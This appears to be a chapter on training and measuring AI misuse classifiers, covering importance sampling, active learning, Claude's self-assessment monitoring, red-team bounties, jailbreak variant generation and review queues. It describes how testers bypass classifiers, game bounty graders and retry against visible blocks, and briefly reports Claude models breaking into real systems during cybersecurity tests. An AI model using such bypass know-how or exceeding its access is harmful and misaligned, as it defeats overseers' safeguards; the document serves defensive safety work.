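The reviewer can do much better by concentrating on high scores. A random 2,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges would contain about 6 misses. Each exchange in that group had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so multiplying the 6 misses by 10 gives the true figure of 60.

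The same method works when the chance of selection varies from one exchange to the next. The estimated number of harmful exchanges is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the exchanges in the sample.

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds exchange i harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the exchange's probability of being sampled. A harmful exchange with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 if it is sampled and 0 if it isn't, so on average it counts as 1. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever probabilities the developer chooses, as long as every exchange has a probability above zero and the developer records it.

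An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. With 2,000 reviews, the estimate of 60 would typically be off by about 23 in either direction, so results of 40 or 80 would not be unusual.

The estimate also covers only the exchanges that could have entered the sample. Adding the 120 harmful flags to the estimated 60 misses gives 180 harmful exchanges and a recall of 67%. This recall is too high because it leaves out the misses among the other 979,000 exchanges, which nobody reviewed. If the reviewer read 8,000 of those as well, there would be about a six in seven chance of finding no misses. Otherwise, the reviewer would usually find one, which would add 122 to the estimate. The true number of misses in that group is 20, but finding none would only rule out more than about 370, with 95% confidence.

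Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases where its own models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents in July 2026. To save time, it had used an AI agent to do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully.

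A training set doesn't have to match real traffic as closely as a measurement set does. It can, and usually should, contain a much higher proportion of harmful examples, because a classifier can learn little from 20 harmful examples among 100,000 benign ones. If the developer records π with every label, they can train on the enriched sample and still estimate how the classifier will perform on ordinary traffic.

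### Random, high-score and uncertainty sampling at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2022 system combined several ways of choosing examples because some harms were extremely rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Markov and colleagues first drew a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with the latest version of the classifier. They then used three methods to choose exchanges from that sample for people to label. Using a model's own scores to decide which examples people label next is called active learning.

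Random selection kept part of the labelled data similar to real traffic. It finds few harmful examples, but it can find ones that the classifier scores near zero.

High-score selection takes a random sample of the exchanges that score above a set threshold in each category. This is the quickest way to collect examples of a rare harm. It also collects the classifier's most confident false positives, which make good near-boundary benign examples once a reviewer has corrected their labels. It can't find kinds of harm that the classifier doesn't detect at all.

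Uncertainty sampling chooses exchanges with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain and new labels are most informative. However, some exchanges are uncertain because the policy is unclear, and reviewers are most likely to disagree on those. If a system blocks at 0.9, it may also be better to sample around 0.9 than 0.5, because labels there affect more of the system's decisions. Other versions train several classifiers and choose the exchanges on which they disagree.

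OpenAI then reweighted the selected examples so that no one kind of traffic would dominate. It grouped them by metadata that the paper doesn't specify and gave each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 examples would get ten times the weight of a group with 100, rather than a hundred times. OpenAI also changed the mix of selection methods over time, depending on which categories it most wanted to improve.

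To test active learning, the researchers compared it with purely random selection. Both versions started with the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 of them, and added those to the training data after people had labelled them. The table shows how often each label appeared among the chosen examples:

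| Label | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| No harmful label | 96.57% | 59.54% | – |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling, depending on the category. About 40% of the examples it selected had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Classifiers trained with active learning also improved more in every category on a fixed set of about 5,500 production samples.

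The exact ratios for the rarest harms are unreliable. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 examples chosen over the three rounds, random selection found about two hateful threats, and finding one more would have cut the ratio from 22 to about 15. The overall advantage is too large to be due to chance. But the experiment tested the three methods only in combination, so it can't show whether high-score selection would have done nearly as well without uncertainty sampling.

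Some subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds. OpenAI gave a language model the ones it had found, asked for more like them, and had people label the results, which improved the classifier. Performance fell when the researchers skipped the labelling, generated twice as much text as they had labelled data, and assumed that it matched the prompts. They suspect that noisy examples help when a developer has almost no data but hurt once it has a large, clean set.

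A developer can also use production text that nobody has labelled. OpenAI trained a second network to distinguish public text from production text using the classifier's features. It trained the classifier to produce features that made this difficult, so that what it learned from public text would also apply to production text. With labels only on public data, adding 100,000 unlabelled production examples raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.06 to 0.28. Once the training set also included synthetic data and 60,000 labelled production examples, the gain was only 0.01, and the score for hate fell from 0.84 to 0.82. The technique is therefore mostly useful early on, before reviewers have labelled much traffic.

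### Pinterest's daily measurement

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses classifier scores to choose a sample, then removes the scores' influence from the result. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate each day's prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. An image that a million people saw therefore counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw.

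Each item gets a weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from the site's safety models. At each draw, the chance of picking an item is p, its weight divided by the sum of all weights. If γ is 0, the risk score has no effect. If ν and γ are both 1, doubling an item's views or its risk score roughly doubles its chance. The small constant ε gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. New content may not have a score yet, so the system can give it the day's median score instead of leaving it out.

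A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimated prevalence is

Σ (C·y / p) / Σ (C / p), summed over the sample,

with y equal to 1 for a violation. The top of the fraction estimates the number of violating views and the bottom estimates the number of all views. It is the estimator from the earlier example, counting views instead of exchanges. A chatbot exchange normally has one reader, so an AI developer could set C to 1 and use s^γ + ε as the weight.

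The system can choose a sample without holding the whole day's content in memory. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept. Storing the cut-off lets Pinterest estimate each item's chance of selection afterwards.

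In a simulation, sampling by views and risk scores gave narrower confidence intervals than sampling by views alone with the same number of labels. In a year of daily production runs at Pinterest, using risk scores also raised the share of violations in the sample across multiple policy areas. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential. When the company updates the risk model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their prevalence estimates agree. A worse risk model should widen the confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

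A developer can rely too heavily on the risk score. A high γ puts more violations in the sample, but it gives the occasional low-scoring violation a very large weight. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is C/p for each sampled item. If 100 items each have an a of 1 and one item has an a of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

Weighting corrects for how Pinterest chose the items but does nothing about wrong labels. The language model labels over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review, and on test items labelled by experts its F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. For rare violations, even a small rate of wrong labels matters. If r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly labels as violations, the corrected figure is

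true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.02%, r is 95% and f is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then about 0.12%, six times the true value. The formula recovers 0.02%, but only if the developer knows f very precisely. A developer who thought f was 0.11% would get about 0.009%, less than half the true prevalence. Pinterest generally doesn't apply the correction in production. It tracks r and f over time instead, partly by sending a random share of each day's items to human reviewers.

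### User reports

Users can point out mistakes that scores would not reveal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that often blocked harmless requests, it asked users to report incorrect flags. They could click thumbs-down, run a feedback command in its coding tool or file an appeal, according to a company post quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic uses these reports to tune the classifiers.

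User reports are mostly useful for finding false positives, because a nurse whose question the system blocked has a reason to complain, while someone who got instructions for a scam does not. Users also can't report a flag they can't see. Some of Fable 5's safeguards, which concerned the development of advanced language models, were at first invisible to users. Anthropic then made flagged requests switch visibly to an older model, which probably also gave the company more reports to learn from.

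User reports are a poor measure of how much harm there is, even on a public site where anyone can report what they see. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that some users don't report this content because they were looking for it. Some appeals will probably also come from people who were attempting misuse, so a developer can use an appeal as a reason to review an exchange but not as its label.

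### A stronger classifier run offline

A developer can also search the log with a classifier that is too slow or needs too much computing to use during the conversation. Computing is a serious limit on live classifiers. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model, according to *Exstill*. Offline, the developer can run a large model on a sample of the log, or on one period that looks suspicious, without making users wait.

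Anthropic discovered that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for a large amount of contractor traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during that period, because there were no earlier flags to search. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

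Narrowing 133 million conversations to 62 made human review possible, but it depended on Sonnet 5 recognising the harmful ones. Reviewers can estimate how often the model flagged conversations wrongly by reading the flagged transcripts, but they would need to read a sample of unflagged transcripts to find harmful conversations it missed.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude check its own conversations as they happen. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which adds a short instruction after each response asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything.

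The method needs little extra computation because it reuses the KV cache, which stores calculations the model made while reading and answering. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, and agreement can differ a lot from recall. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them with no false positives. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, it finds 624. It might also find none or all of the other 200, so its recall could be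 from 62% to 82%. If some of the stronger classifier's flags are wrong, that range is unreliable.

The way Anthropic trained Claude could also raise the agreement. According to 凤凰网, a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, assigning priority scores close to the teacher's. If the classifier in the test shares the teacher's misunderstandings of the policy, Claude may have learned to repeat them, and those errors would count as successes in the test.

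Claude seems to have learned more than a list of known harms. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, staying at 80% or more for fraud. This matters for choosing training examples because a classifier that recognises only known harms can't point reviewers to new ones. More capable models also did better. Across four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

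Self-assessment was much less effective as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that blocking based on self-assessment would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. They get no such feedback when self-assessment is used offline.

A 1% false-positive rate is high for choosing which conversations people read, because harmful exchanges are so rare that wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. Anthropic groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. Wrong flags tend to cluster in certain accounts, because a security researcher, for example, may ask similar harmless questions all day. If they fell at random, an account with 100 harmless conversations would get one wrong flag on average and would have about a one in ten million chance of getting ten. A developer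 who trained on heavily flagged accounts without reviewing them could teach the next classifier to flag security research.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. If a developer added every exchange it may lawfully keep from such an account to the training set, the classifier would mostly learn how that customer writes. Applying OpenAI's square-root rule by account would give a customer with 100,000 flagged exchanges 100 times the weight of a customer with 10, instead of 10,000 times.

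## Turning red-team successes into training examples

A new attack may already have been used to cause harm by the time it appears in the production logs, so developers ask testers to look for attacks first. Successful attacks are rare, many repeat one another, and some turn out not to be harmful, so the developer has to check them and expand the set before training on it.

### Who finds the attacks

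A developer's own staff can attack a classifier long before its release. Anthropic also lets outside organisations test its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* credits the UK AI Security Institute and two companies, Haize Labs and Grey Swan, with testing prototypes. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI with testing later versions.

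Experts like these can find attacks that paid volunteers miss. When Anthropic tested a two-stage classifier, no participant in its bounty programme found a single approach that got detailed answers to all eight weapons questions. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic pays threat-intelligence vendors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for leaked keys to accounts that are exempt from its classifiers, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The jailbreaks they find are probably closer to real misuse than anything a hired tester writes. However, a forum post may contain only a prompt and a claim that it works, so the developer has to run the attack to check.

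Some reports come from researchers at other companies, such as the Amazon team whose finding led Anthropic to retrain a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026. Language models can also write far more attacks, but their quality is much less reliable.

### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Anthropic ran its first bounty for these classifiers through HackerOne, a company that connects security researchers with firms that want their systems tested. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, mostly applicants whom Claude 3 Opus had scored highly for effort, skill and ethics. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them.

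The testers tried to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions it answered. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's average answer. For most of the programme, testers could see which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once.

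Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about working hours. It estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, so the average payment was about $20 an hour. No report answered all ten questions. Anthropic discarded 28 of the reports: 17 were not applicable, 9 attacked the wrong subject and 2 had been replaced by resubmissions.

Many of the best remaining reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading system than by getting past the classifier. Some testers reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that scored points because of their length. When Anthropic's staff read such answers, they found many that would not have helped anyone carry out the harmful task. If a developer labelled every answer that earned a payment as harmful, the classifier would learn to flag ordinary laboratory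 work.

A software error made one reported jailbreak seem to get answers to every question, because it sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had made the right decision, so the remedy was to fix the software, and retraining would not have helped.

### What the payment rules encourage

Testers who are paid for an answer with half the detail have little reason to seek the rest. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the fifth question, an answer needed 5 points to pass. Passing answers averaged 5.1, while answers from a helpful-only model averaged 8.6. The collected attacks are therefore weak evidence of how much a more determined person could have extracted with the same methods.

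In later programmes, Cunningham and colleagues added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail in an unguarded model's answer. They also paid more for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, and less for narrower attacks. They gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which improved the reports.

The top reward has risen along with these changes. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, and its safeguards report from that May gives a reward range of $1,500 to $26,000. The report calculates that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that got the model to answer a set of questions on biological threats.

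Paying mainly for universal attacks makes sense for weapons questions, because a novice would need help with many steps. It also produces good training material, because when one approach gets answers to eight different questions, the developer can compare the eight exchanges and see what they have in common. But it gives testers little reason to report a trick that works on only one question. For fraud, where a single answer might do damage, a developer would want to pay for narrow attacks too.

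Free access to a powerful model also attracts people who have no interest in testing it. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attack attempts, they included only accounts whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. A developer should be similarly careful when labeling queries, since one from a tester's account isn't necessarily an attack.

The 2026 terms let Anthropic keep submissions indefinitely and use them for safety research and model development. Participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps criminals from learning attacks that work, but it also prevents other developers from training their classifiers on them.

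If criminals pay more for a jailbreak than Anthropic offers as a bounty, some testers may sell to them instead, and the training data would then lack some of the most valuable attacks. Anthropic therefore plans to compare its bounties with black-market prices, and may raise the bounties if they are too low.

### From one attack to a set of training pairs

Even well-paid red-team programmes yield very few serious successes. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, which received about 1.7 million attack queries. These revealed 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, about one per 80,000 queries, so the developer has to get as much as possible out of each successful attack.

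To confirm that a red-team success was harmful, the developer first needs the exact exchange. Anthropic required testers to submit message identifiers, and if at least two answers passed the initial grading, it retrieved the originals and graded them again. Testers also supplied plain versions of any disguised answers.

For grading, a language model extracts the key details from five answers by a helpful-only model and combines them into a list of topics. If the list had 12 topics and a helpful-only answer covered 8 on average, a tester's answer would have needed to cover 4 to pass in the first bounty. In Anthropic's later automated tests, 2 would have been enough, provided another model agreed that the text really answered the question. Neither threshold comes from the policy, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the exchange violates the policy.

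**Deciding what to convert first.** In 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. If existing tools can already do what the jailbreak enables, the level is 0.

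On this scale, an attack's severity can fall even if the attack stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. In December 2021 that would have been serious, but today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak rates 0. Labels can change for the same reason. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a stored example may no longer count as harmful once those models can easily find the vulnerability.

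An attack with a low rating can still be useful for training, because a minor bypass that works on many requests may reveal a gap in the training data that a more serious attack could also exploit.

**Removing duplicates.** A tester may try hundreds of slightly different prompts before one works, then reuse that approach on every question. If the developer adds all of these to the training set, one person's habits could outweigh every other attack. Grouping exchanges by approach and keeping a few from each group prevents this. It also helps to put all of a tester's work in either the training set or the test set. Cunningham and colleagues built one test set of about 7,000 exchanges using only testers whose work had never gone into training.

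**Describing the pattern and writing variants.** In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model read a successful attack, summarise its strategy and then write a similar attack aimed at a different harmful request. They call this "jailbreak proliferation". Writing the summary first probably helps the model copy the method and not just the wording. The variants need checking, because a changed attack may no longer work or ask for anything harmful.

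**Writing benign examples in the same form.** Suppose the attack hides a request for prohibited chemistry in a scene from a play. If every play in the training set is an attack, the classifier can learn to flag plays. The developer needs examples of all four combinations:

| | Prohibited chemistry | Permitted chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Scene from a play | Harmful | Benign, such as a character explaining how soap is made |
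| Ordinary question | Harmful | Benign, such as a question about how soap is made |

The ratio of harmful to benign examples also matters. With 1,000 harmful plays and 10 benign ones, a classifier that flagged every play would classify about 99% of the training plays correctly. With 1,000 of each, flagging every play would be correct only half the time, so the classifier would have to learn something about the chemistry to do better. Anthropic's synthetic data pipeline provides some of this balance automatically because it applies its transformations to both harmful and benign examples.

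Developers sometimes penalise a prompt's form anyway. Anthropic trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the message. This is a reasonable choice for a weapons policy because the classifier can't reliably judge content it can't read, but it also blocks people making puzzles.

### Attacks written by models

Automated red teaming needs no human attacker. In Anthropic's version, a helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question from the synthetic data. It outlines a conversation in stages, then writes each stage in full, which lets it produce long, multi-turn attacks. Other models judge whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the attacking model receives samples from it when writing new ones. This should raise the success rate,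 but it could also make the attacks more alike.

When Anthropic trained on every attack that met these criteria, the classifiers flagged too many harmless prompts and did worse on Anthropic's automated tests. Many of the "successful" attacks had not produced an answer to the original question, so the classifiers learned to treat loosely related text as harmful. Anthropic then compared the answer from each attack with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough.

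To balance the remaining attacks, Anthropic generated a nearly equal number of benign conversations about harmful topics, with questions such as whether international law bans chemical weapons and how civilians can protect themselves. Together, the two sets usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This data improved the prototype classifiers from the first bounty, but Anthropic left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the benign conversations were too close to the harmful categories. The company published no figures for the size of the benefit or the harm.

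The two results may differ because the later policy had a much longer list of harmless categories. That list already included basic information about chemical weapons, so the extra conversations may have added little except doubtful labels. These conversations shared the attacks' topic but not necessarily their form, so they did little to stop the classifier from penalising the form alone. A harmless example in the same form, such as a play about making soap, would do more to prevent this and would be much easier to label correctly.

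### Rapid response

Rapid response means accepting that some attacks will succeed and retraining the classifier soon after discovering them. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on six published attack strategies. They took one successful example of each, generated 1,000 variants per strategy, and trained Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, on the variants and on ordinary benign queries. They set the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The classifier screened prompts for three different models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

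New attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen in training, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of ordinary queries rose only slightly.

Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers repeated the observed examples in training, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants per strategy. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and the trend was uneven.

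Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. The rules worked well on new attacks that used the same strategies but much worse when the strategies changed. The retrained classifier held up better, so it had evidently learned more than the attacks' surface wording.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty programme. It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained the classifier on those. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because in practice a developer can't train on attacks that nobody has sent yet. But the programme used the same ten questions throughout, so the classifier could have improved partly by learning those questions.

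The new classifier also wrongly flagged more of the graduate-level biology questions in GPQA, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from flagging more biology of any kind. Anthropic expects that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could add days. Anthropic estimates that it can often complete such adjustments in 1 to 10 days, but it expects to need weeks or months if an attack exposes a deeper weakness that requires a new defence or a different design. Training is a small part of the delay, so discovering attacks sooner and deploying faster would usually help a developer more than speeding up training.

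The same report predicts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. One day in five is about 73 days a year. Anthropic considers this tolerable because it expects someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm, because the fix would come too late.

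The US government restricted Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic announced the repair, a new classifier, on June 30. Those 18 days included negotiations with the government and a review of the evidence, so they don't show how long the technical work took. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extremely strong. The block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report.

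### Attacks of a new kind

Training on known attacks may do little against an attack that works differently, and experiments so far have only partly addressed this concern. Peng and colleagues trained on examples of all six strategies and tested on variations of the same six, so they didn't measure whether training on five would help against the sixth. They also simulated adaptation with prepared variants instead of letting attackers study the updated classifier and respond.

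Anthropic expects repairs to protect against unfamiliar attacks, and cites its earlier test on jailbreaks that used transformations absent from training. The output classifier performed strongly on that test but, for the reasons already given, the result is weak evidence for this expectation.

However, before turning to classifiers, Anthropic's researchers trained the main model itself on successful red-team attacks, and in preliminary experiments the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. A classifier may generalise better because its task is narrower, but the result is a reason to test whether the improvement carries over to each new setting.

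The clearest example involves classifiers that read prompts and answers separately. Testers found attacks whose harmful meaning was clear only to someone who read both together. More training examples could not have fully solved this, because the output classifier did not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues instead had their existing input classifier read the whole exchange, without training it specially for the new task. This exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious attacks.

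Training on known attacks can still help by forcing attackers to use methods that make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had beaten the older classifiers to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The smaller drop with the second attack suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

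The objection therefore applies most strongly to a developer who responds to every red-team success by generating more data. The developer can first show a reviewer only what the classifier could see. If the reviewer recognises the harm, more training examples may well help; otherwise, the classifier needs different input or the system needs another defence.

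## The labelling queue and the people who decide

Red-team successes, samples from the production logs and doubtful synthetic examples wait in a labelling queue until someone decides whether they break the policy. Besides detecting possible harm, a company needs trained reviewers, somewhere for them to work, a record of each decision and a way to report crimes, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), which announces an addition to the organisation's free review software.

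### From arrival to decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which common pesticides are most toxic to people and how long they stay on clothing. The output classifier stops the answer partway, and the user appeals. The software puts the exchange in the labelling queue with its scores and the reason it was added. The reason matters later because a batch of appeals will contain far more wrong flags than a random sample of flags.

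The software then looks for near-copies. If 40 other users asked almost the same thing, a reviewer can decide one case and apply the label to the rest. The software should group exchanges only when both the questions and the answers match, since the model may have refused one user and told another what dose is lethal. For images, it can find many of the copies by comparing hashes. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes matching uploads against abuse images already identified by its own staff or by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Reviewers then have to look at fewer of these images, which also helps the victims, because each viewing harms the child again, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

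Next, a language model reads the exchange and the policy and suggests a label. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner can do this, and OpenAI has released an open version called gpt-oss-safeguard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgments and teaching it to explain them. Because the model reads the policy as text, the developer can change it without retraining the model. But a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex risks, so the suggestion is provisional. Here the model suggests "harmful", citing a rule against helping to poison people.

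The software ranks the exchange by how serious the harm would be and how uncertain the label is. A model's own score can be a poor measure of uncertainty. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, researchers at Meta found that models that reason before answering give scores close to 0 or 1, because they have usually reached a conclusion before they produce the score. They got more useful scores by running the model several times on the same case and combining the results, though going beyond four runs helped little. If three runs out of four label the pesticide question harmful, it is both serious and uncertain, so it goes near the front of the queue.

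The first reviewer marks the exchange benign, because farm workers need to know this information. A second reviewer, who can't see that decision, marks it harmful. A second review makes sense only for severe and uncertain cases, and for a small random share of everything else, so that the developer also learns how often reviewers disagree on cases that look easy.

A policy expert reads both reviewers' reasons and finds both defensible. The policy forbids help with poisoning and allows safety information, but it doesn't cover facts that serve both purposes. The expert decides to allow general facts about toxicity and contamination, but not doses or ways to avoid detection. The expert then labels the exchange "benign" and adds the distinction to the policy.

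If the expert settled the case without changing the policy, the next two reviewers could easily disagree in the same way. Changing the policy means someone has to find earlier decisions that relied on the old wording and check them again. For the Fable 5 biology update, Anthropic settled the new policy before producing training data. Producing the data first would have meant labelling some of it twice.

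### When more arrives than people can read

Suppose 5,000 exchanges reach the queue each day and the reviewers can decide on 4,000. The backlog grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 30,000 after a month. If reviewers take the oldest exchange first, a new arrival then waits seven and a half days. After three months it waits more than three weeks, and the developer may have to delete it before anyone reviews it.

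PPC Land reports that Meta's expert reviewers train for about two months before labelling real cases, and then produce several hundred labels a week, each of which goes through several rounds of review. If one reviewer makes 400 decisions a week, 4,000 a day takes 70 people, and keeping up with the other 1,000 would mean hiring 17 or 18 more. The backlog would grow by about 60,000 while the new reviewers trained, and after that they would only keep it from growing further.

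Some exchanges will therefore go unread, and the developer needs a rule for choosing them. Here is one way to divide the 4,000 decisions:

| Use of reviewers' time | Decisions per day |
|---|---:|
| Exchanges with the most severe possible harm | 2,400 |
| The most uncertain of the rest | 800 |
| A random sample of the remaining 1,800 | 400 |
| Second opinions | 400 |
| Total | 4,000 |

Reviewers read 3,600 different exchanges and leave 1,400 unread. The unread total is more than 1,000 because second opinions also use up decisions. The developer uses a random sample to estimate how many of the unread exchanges are harmful. The sample is drawn from 1,800 exchanges, each with a 1 in 4.5 chance of selection, so if reviewers find 4 harmful ones, the estimate is 18 in the whole group, including 14 unread. If that estimate starts to rise, the developer knows that the ranking is missing something.

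The rows for severity and uncertainty serve different purposes. A plainly harmful exchange may need urgent action against an account, but the classifier learns little from it. An uncertain exchange may be harmless and still be a valuable training example. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers mentions a Google tool that prioritises images for review by how likely they are to show abuse. That is sensible for finding victims quickly, but abusive images that the tool scores too low go to the back of the queue.

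A company with little traffic may not need to choose which flagged items people review. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff review all flagged content by hand. It sent 516 reports of child abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2025, about ten a week.

### OpenAI's image classifier

A developer can also shorten the queue by sending it fewer wrong flags. In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier for child sexual abuse images that are too new for hash matching to recognise. It scores each image, and reviewers can use the scores to decide what to look at first. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in OpenAI's early internal evaluations, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly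 as many abusive ones as the existing system. Its flags were also about twice as likely to be correct.

The doubling follows from the 48%. If the old system flags N images and A of them are abusive, its precision is A/N. The new one flags 0.52N images and finds the same A, so its precision is

A / 0.52N ≈ 1.92 × A/N.

El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the new classifier's flags in tests on production images. If the 48% applies to the same images, the old system's precision was about 37.5%. For every 1,000 images that the old system flagged, the comparison would be:

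| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total to review | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old system | 375 | 625 | 1,000 | 37.5% |
| New classifier | 375 | 145 | 520 | 72% |

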